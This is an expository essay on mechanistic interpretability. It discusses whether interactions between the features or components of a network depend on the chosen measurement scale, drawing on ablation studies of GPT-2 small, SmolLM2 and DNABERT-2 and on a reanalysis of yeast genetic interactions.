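We can tell the three networks apart by their hidden states. If we set the hidden unit for log x to zero, the logarithm network outputs 5, as if x were 1. The multiplying network outputs 0 if we set its signal for x to zero, and the squaring network outputs −1 if we set (x + y)²/4 to zero.

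### Separate mechanisms can imply different scales

Even if two features act through separate mechanisms, the scale on which their effects add depends on how those mechanisms combine.

An additive scale may be evidence that the network sums. If two symptoms are independent both among people with a disease and among people without it, their effects on the log-odds of disease add, as in the classifier Blücher and colleagues considered.

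If an event requires passing two successive stages, the probabilities of passing them multiply, so effects on separate stages add in log p. Suppose a forged cheque has to pass two independent checks. One feature raises its chance of passing the first check from 0.2 to 0.6, and another raises its chance of passing the second from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of passing both is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with only the first, 0.16 with only the second, and 0.48 with both. The second difference is zero in log p, but +0.12 in probability and +0.23 in log-odds.

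The features may also be independent sufficient causes, each able to produce the event alone. The event then fails to happen only if every cause fails, so

1 − p = a(x) · b(y) · c,

where a, b and c are the probabilities that the first feature, the second feature and the background fail to cause it. The effects therefore add in log(1−p). Suppose the background causes the event with probability 0.1, and each feature, when present, causes it with probability 0.5. The chance that nothing happens is 0.9 with neither feature, 0.45 with one and 0.225 with both.

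| Scale | Neither | Either one | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1−p) | −0.105 | −0.799 | −1.492 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.775 | −0.225 |
| Log-odds | −2.197 | 0.201 | 1.237 | −1.36 |

Neither mechanism affects the other. The second feature adds less because the first has often already caused the event. Log-odds alone would show a strong negative interaction, which might wrongly suggest that one feature suppresses the other.

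If we assume separate mechanisms, we can use the joint output to test how they combine. Given probabilities of 0.1 with neither feature and 0.55 with either one alone, independent sufficient causes predict 0.775 with both, while summed evidence predicts 0.931. Successive stages would require a probability of 3.025, so we can rule them out. But the test is weak for rare events. When p is small, log-odds are almost equal to log p, so summed evidence and successive stages predict nearly the same joint output. Likewise, −log(1−p) is almost equal to p, so independent sufficient causes predict nearly the same joint output as effects that add in probability.

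Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera (2017), in *Genetic Interactions from First Principles*, object that researchers use several definitions of "no interaction" within the same study, so the same result can be an interaction under one definition but not under another. They propose a single measure derived from the rule for independent sufficient causes, and treat any departure from that rule as an interaction. On this definition, the two checks on the cheque interact, because the effects of the features combine before the cheque gets through. This use of the word is consistent, but the measure is unique only because they assumed one way of combining causes.

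Their reanalysis of yeast data shows that this assumption can change whether two mutations appear to interact. The data give growth rates, relative to normal yeast, for strains with one or two altered genes. If a cell with growth rate λ divides within time t with probability p = 1 − exp(−λt), then log(1−p) is −λt, so under their rule the effects on growth rates add. The original study multiplied the relative rates instead. Suppose each of two mutations halves the growth rate. Multiplying predicts that the double mutant grows at a quarter of the normal rate, while adding the losses predicts that it doesn't grow. If it does grow at a quarter of the normal rate, the mutations have no interaction under the multiplicative rule but a positive one under the additive rule.

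For pairs of essential genes, Fernandez-de-Cossio and colleagues set the cut-offs so that both rules selected the same number of interactions. Each rule left out about 18% of the interactions that the other selected. Positive interactions outnumbered negative ones under the additive rule, the reverse of the original result.

### What a network lets us do

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every hidden value, replace any of them and run the same input again. A psychologist, by contrast, cannot set the strength of someone's memory to a chosen value and rerun the same moment. A biologist can delete a gene, but cannot record every molecule in a cell and then hold some of them fixed.

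In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) added chosen amounts to the activations of between 1 and 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention heads. This was usually enough to make a language model perform a task that the prompt did not explain, such as translating English into French. When they varied two neurons at once, the effects on the correct token's logit interacted. Part of this interaction could be a shift common to all tokens, because they measured only one logit. To search for these interventions, they used cross-entropy, because it discourages changes that raise many logits together.

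In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into pieces that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Their method relies on simplicity, as the argument for additive scales does, but they look for it in the weights and then test it. Ablating the pieces that an input doesn't need, in any combination, should not change the output much, even when the combination is chosen to do the most damage. They also edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But they note in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy examples.

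Networks with a known mechanism let us check whether separate processing leads to additive effects. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know exactly what each part does. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested 129 of these transformers for interactions between each component and the paths that bypass it. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the hidden state, so the effects of two variables add unless some operation uses both. This supports the inference from separate processing to additive effects, but a search for an additive scale relies on the reverse inference, from additive effects to separate processing, and the product networks are counterexamples to it.

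In ordinary transformers, an interaction may also be small only because the intervention was small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and its bypass equals the output's curvature along the two changes, averaged over the region between the four runs. So halving both changes cuts the interaction to about a quarter.

They scored the attention heads of GPT-2 small in two ways on the task where John gives milk to Mary. One score came from corrupting a head in a clean run, and the other from restoring it in a corrupted run. The difference between the scores is the head's interaction with the rest of the network. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the rankings from the two scores had a correlation of 0.919. When it used unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509.

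### Ablations that reverse an effect

Several studies from 2026 ablated two parts of a network separately and together, which gives the four outputs the two-by-two rule needs. Two of the cases below come from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, one from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and two from *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The numbers are changes from the intact network, averaged over many inputs.

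| Parts ablated | Output | First part | Second part | Both | Interaction in the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small: known circuit, all other heads | Logit difference | −4.8 | −1.44 | −3.68 | Nonremovable |
| SmolLM2: two rows of weights | Loss | +287.2% | +2.2% | +2.1% | Nonremovable |
| GPT-2 small: primary heads, backup heads | Logit difference | −0.28 | −0.30 | −1.30 | Removable |
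| GPT-2 small: two feed-forward layers | Logit difference | −0.37 | −0.52 | −1.11 | Removable |
| DNABERT-2: two rows of weights | Loss | +0.022 | +0.006 | +2.040 | Removable |

The known circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which earlier researchers had identified as the ones that pick out Mary. Using 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with unrelated names. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. These heads therefore help the model choose Mary when the circuit is intact and push it towards John when the circuit is ablated.

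Because the effect changes sign, no monotone transformation of the average logit difference removes the interaction. But the average effect can change sign even if it doesn't on any single prompt, so we need to check individual prompts. Ablating the other heads raised the logit difference in 860 of the 1,000 pairs when the circuit was also ablated. When the circuit was intact, ablating them lowered it by 1.44 on average. The reported confidence interval implies that this loss had a standard deviation of about 1.3 across pairs. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of pairs with a loss is then at least 1.44² / (1.44² + 1.3²), or about 55%. Both effects must therefore occur in roughly 40% of the pairs or more, and the interaction is nonremovable in each of those.

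This conclusion applies to every scale that is a monotone function of the logit difference, such as Mary's probability when John is the only alternative, but not to Mary's probability among all tokens, which also depends on the other logits.

Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated rows of weights that produce unusually large activations in SmolLM2, a small language model. Ablating one row nearly quadrupled the model's loss. Ablating a second row as well brought the loss almost back to normal, although ablating the second row alone slightly raised it. They suspected an error, so they repeated the measurements with separate code and got the same values. These losses are averages, so the slight rise and the recovery could come from different text.

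### Ablations that keep their sign

In the other three cases, neither ablation's average effect changes sign, so some change of scale could make the averages additive.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* concerns two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, again on the task with John and Mary. Three primary heads normally write the right name, and eight backup heads can take over from them. The intact model has an average logit difference of 2.57. Ablating the primaries lowers it by 0.28 and ablating the backups lowers it by 0.30, but ablating both groups lowers it by 1.30. The eleven heads' separate effects add up to only 0.67. The effects of the two groups would be additive if we measured the output as the odds of Mary over John raised to the power of about 2.2. The only obvious reason to use that scale is that it removes the interaction.

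Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the two feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small as it completed phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the output as the average logit of the later years minus that of the others. Each layer mattered more once the other was ablated, and they concluded that the layers' functions overlap. Earlier researchers had instead described most of the model's early layers as a chain, in which each layer relies on the ones before it, so ablating one should make the next matter less. Because the interaction is removable, another scale could reverse its sign and make the same outputs look like a chain. The conclusion that the functions overlap therefore needs either an argument for measuring the output in logits or evidence from inside the layers.

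DNABERT-2 is a network trained to fill in missing pieces of DNA. Disrupting either of two of its rows alone barely raises the loss, but disrupting both raises it by 2.04. This is much like the soft AND that the two-by-two rule classified as removable. Tzanakakis and colleagues also fitted models to many combinations of ten such rows and tested them on 20 held-out combinations. When they halved the rows, an additive model explained 51.7% of the variance in the loss, and a model with all 45 pairwise terms explained 88.8%. When they ablated the rows, the shares were 58.1% and 79.0%.

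Neither model included a global nonlinearity, so curvature in the loss could account for some of the improvement. Measurements of other pairs could help settle this. If a single rising curve explained all the interactions, any two other rows that each raise the loss more on their own than either of these two would also have to raise it by at least 2.04 together. A single exception would show that no monotone scale makes the effects of the ten rows additive.

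Components can also show almost no interaction on the scale that researchers happen to use. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied how language models copy irrelevant words from earlier in a prompt. For example, after reading that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, a model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. They ablated three groups of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, in different combinations, and measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and the distracting one. One group affected many kinds of relation, another a family of related kinds, and the third a single kind.

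The groups raised the difference by about 2.9, 1.0 and 1.2 respectively. An additive model had an R² of 0.572, and including every interaction between the groups raised it only to 0.578. The remaining 42% of the variance comes from differences between cases that received the same ablation, which no model can explain if its only input is which groups were missing. The additive model therefore captures about 99% of the variance that such a model can explain.

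If all the combinations were equally common, interactions this small could not reverse the sign of any group's average effect. But which group has the second-largest effect could still depend on whether the first group is present or ablated, because 1.0 and 1.2 are so close. No change of scale would remove such an interaction, just as none makes xy + z additive. Interactions that differ between relations could also cancel out in a single regression. Zheng and Shi say that the groups are not independent modules, even though their effects nearly add.

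### Do only nonremovable interactions count?

The work of Loftus and of Wagenmakers and colleagues suggests a strict view of these results. If no scale is privileged, a removable interaction is partly a product of the scale we chose, and only a nonremovable one is evidence about the network's structure. On this view, the interaction between the primary and backup heads is not evidence about that structure, because raising the odds to the power of 2.2 removes it.

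The view is largely right for evidence from outputs alone, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports what happens inside the model. When the primary heads are ablated, the backup heads' output grows in size by 15%, compared with 0.6% for randomly chosen heads. This growth is a change in the hidden states, so no choice of output scale can remove it. The backups' direct contribution to the logit difference also rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after ablating the primaries lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response affects the result.

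Ablating the primaries also changes the divisors in the network's normalisations, which could make the result misleading. But when the researchers held the divisors at their original values, the backups' effects still grew about 81% as much.

The details depend on the kind of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets the heads' outputs to zero. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead replaced them with activations from unrelated prompts, three of the four backups most similar to the primaries had about the same effect whether or not the primaries were present. Other backups did respond. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.24 when the primaries were also ablated, but raised it by 0.36 when they were intact. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) also reproduced the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small, so more than one set of measurements supports the general phenomenon.

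Philosophers call this situation preemption. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) explains it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, her throw decides whether the bottle breaks. In GPT-2 small, ablating the backups lowered the logit difference by 0.74, and ablating the primaries by only 0.14. When the researchers held various later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

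A removable interaction can therefore reflect a real dependence between parts of a network. A nonremovable interaction can also arise without any part that detects the combination before the features are added. For example, the function 1 − (x + y − 1)² computes XOR when x and y are each 0 or 1. It adds x and y first, then applies a curve that rises and then falls, and the interaction comes entirely from that curve. The softmax can have a similar effect when there are three or more classes.

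Knowing that an interaction is nonremovable also doesn't tell us how the network produces it. In SmolLM2, the two rows whose damage cancels point in unusually similar directions, so they are not simply opposites. Tzanakakis and colleagues propose no mechanism. We know more about how the backup heads work, although their interaction with the primary heads is removable.

### When internal evidence justifies a scale

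Finding a hidden value on which the effects add is not enough to justify a scale, because we can read any positive activation h as log h, just as we can change the scale of an output. In the multiplying network, the logarithm of the final activation is additive in x and y, and changing that activation changes the output exactly as expected, even though the network contains no addition.

We need to find the operation that joins the features. In the logarithm network, one signal depends only on x, another depends only on y, and a weighted sum combines them. We can check this by changing x and confirming that only its signal changes. We can then replace that signal with its value for another input and confirm that the sum changes by the same amount whatever y is. Because the network adds the signals, we have a reason to measure them in their own units, which here are logarithms. If we ran the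 same checks on the multiplying network, we would find two separate signals that the network multiplies.

The last layer is linear, which is a good reason to measure the direct contributions of components in logit differences, at least while the normalisation is nearly constant. But this linearity doesn't justify using the same scale for the words in a prompt. Two features could add at the input to a neuron and interact in its output, so a scale that suits one step may not suit the whole network.

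The answer also depends on how we divide the network into parts. Most of these ablation studies treat attention heads as the units, but Bushnaq and colleagues found computations spread across several heads. If two heads each carry half of one computation, ablating them separately and together will measure an interaction between the two halves, even if they aren't separate mechanisms.
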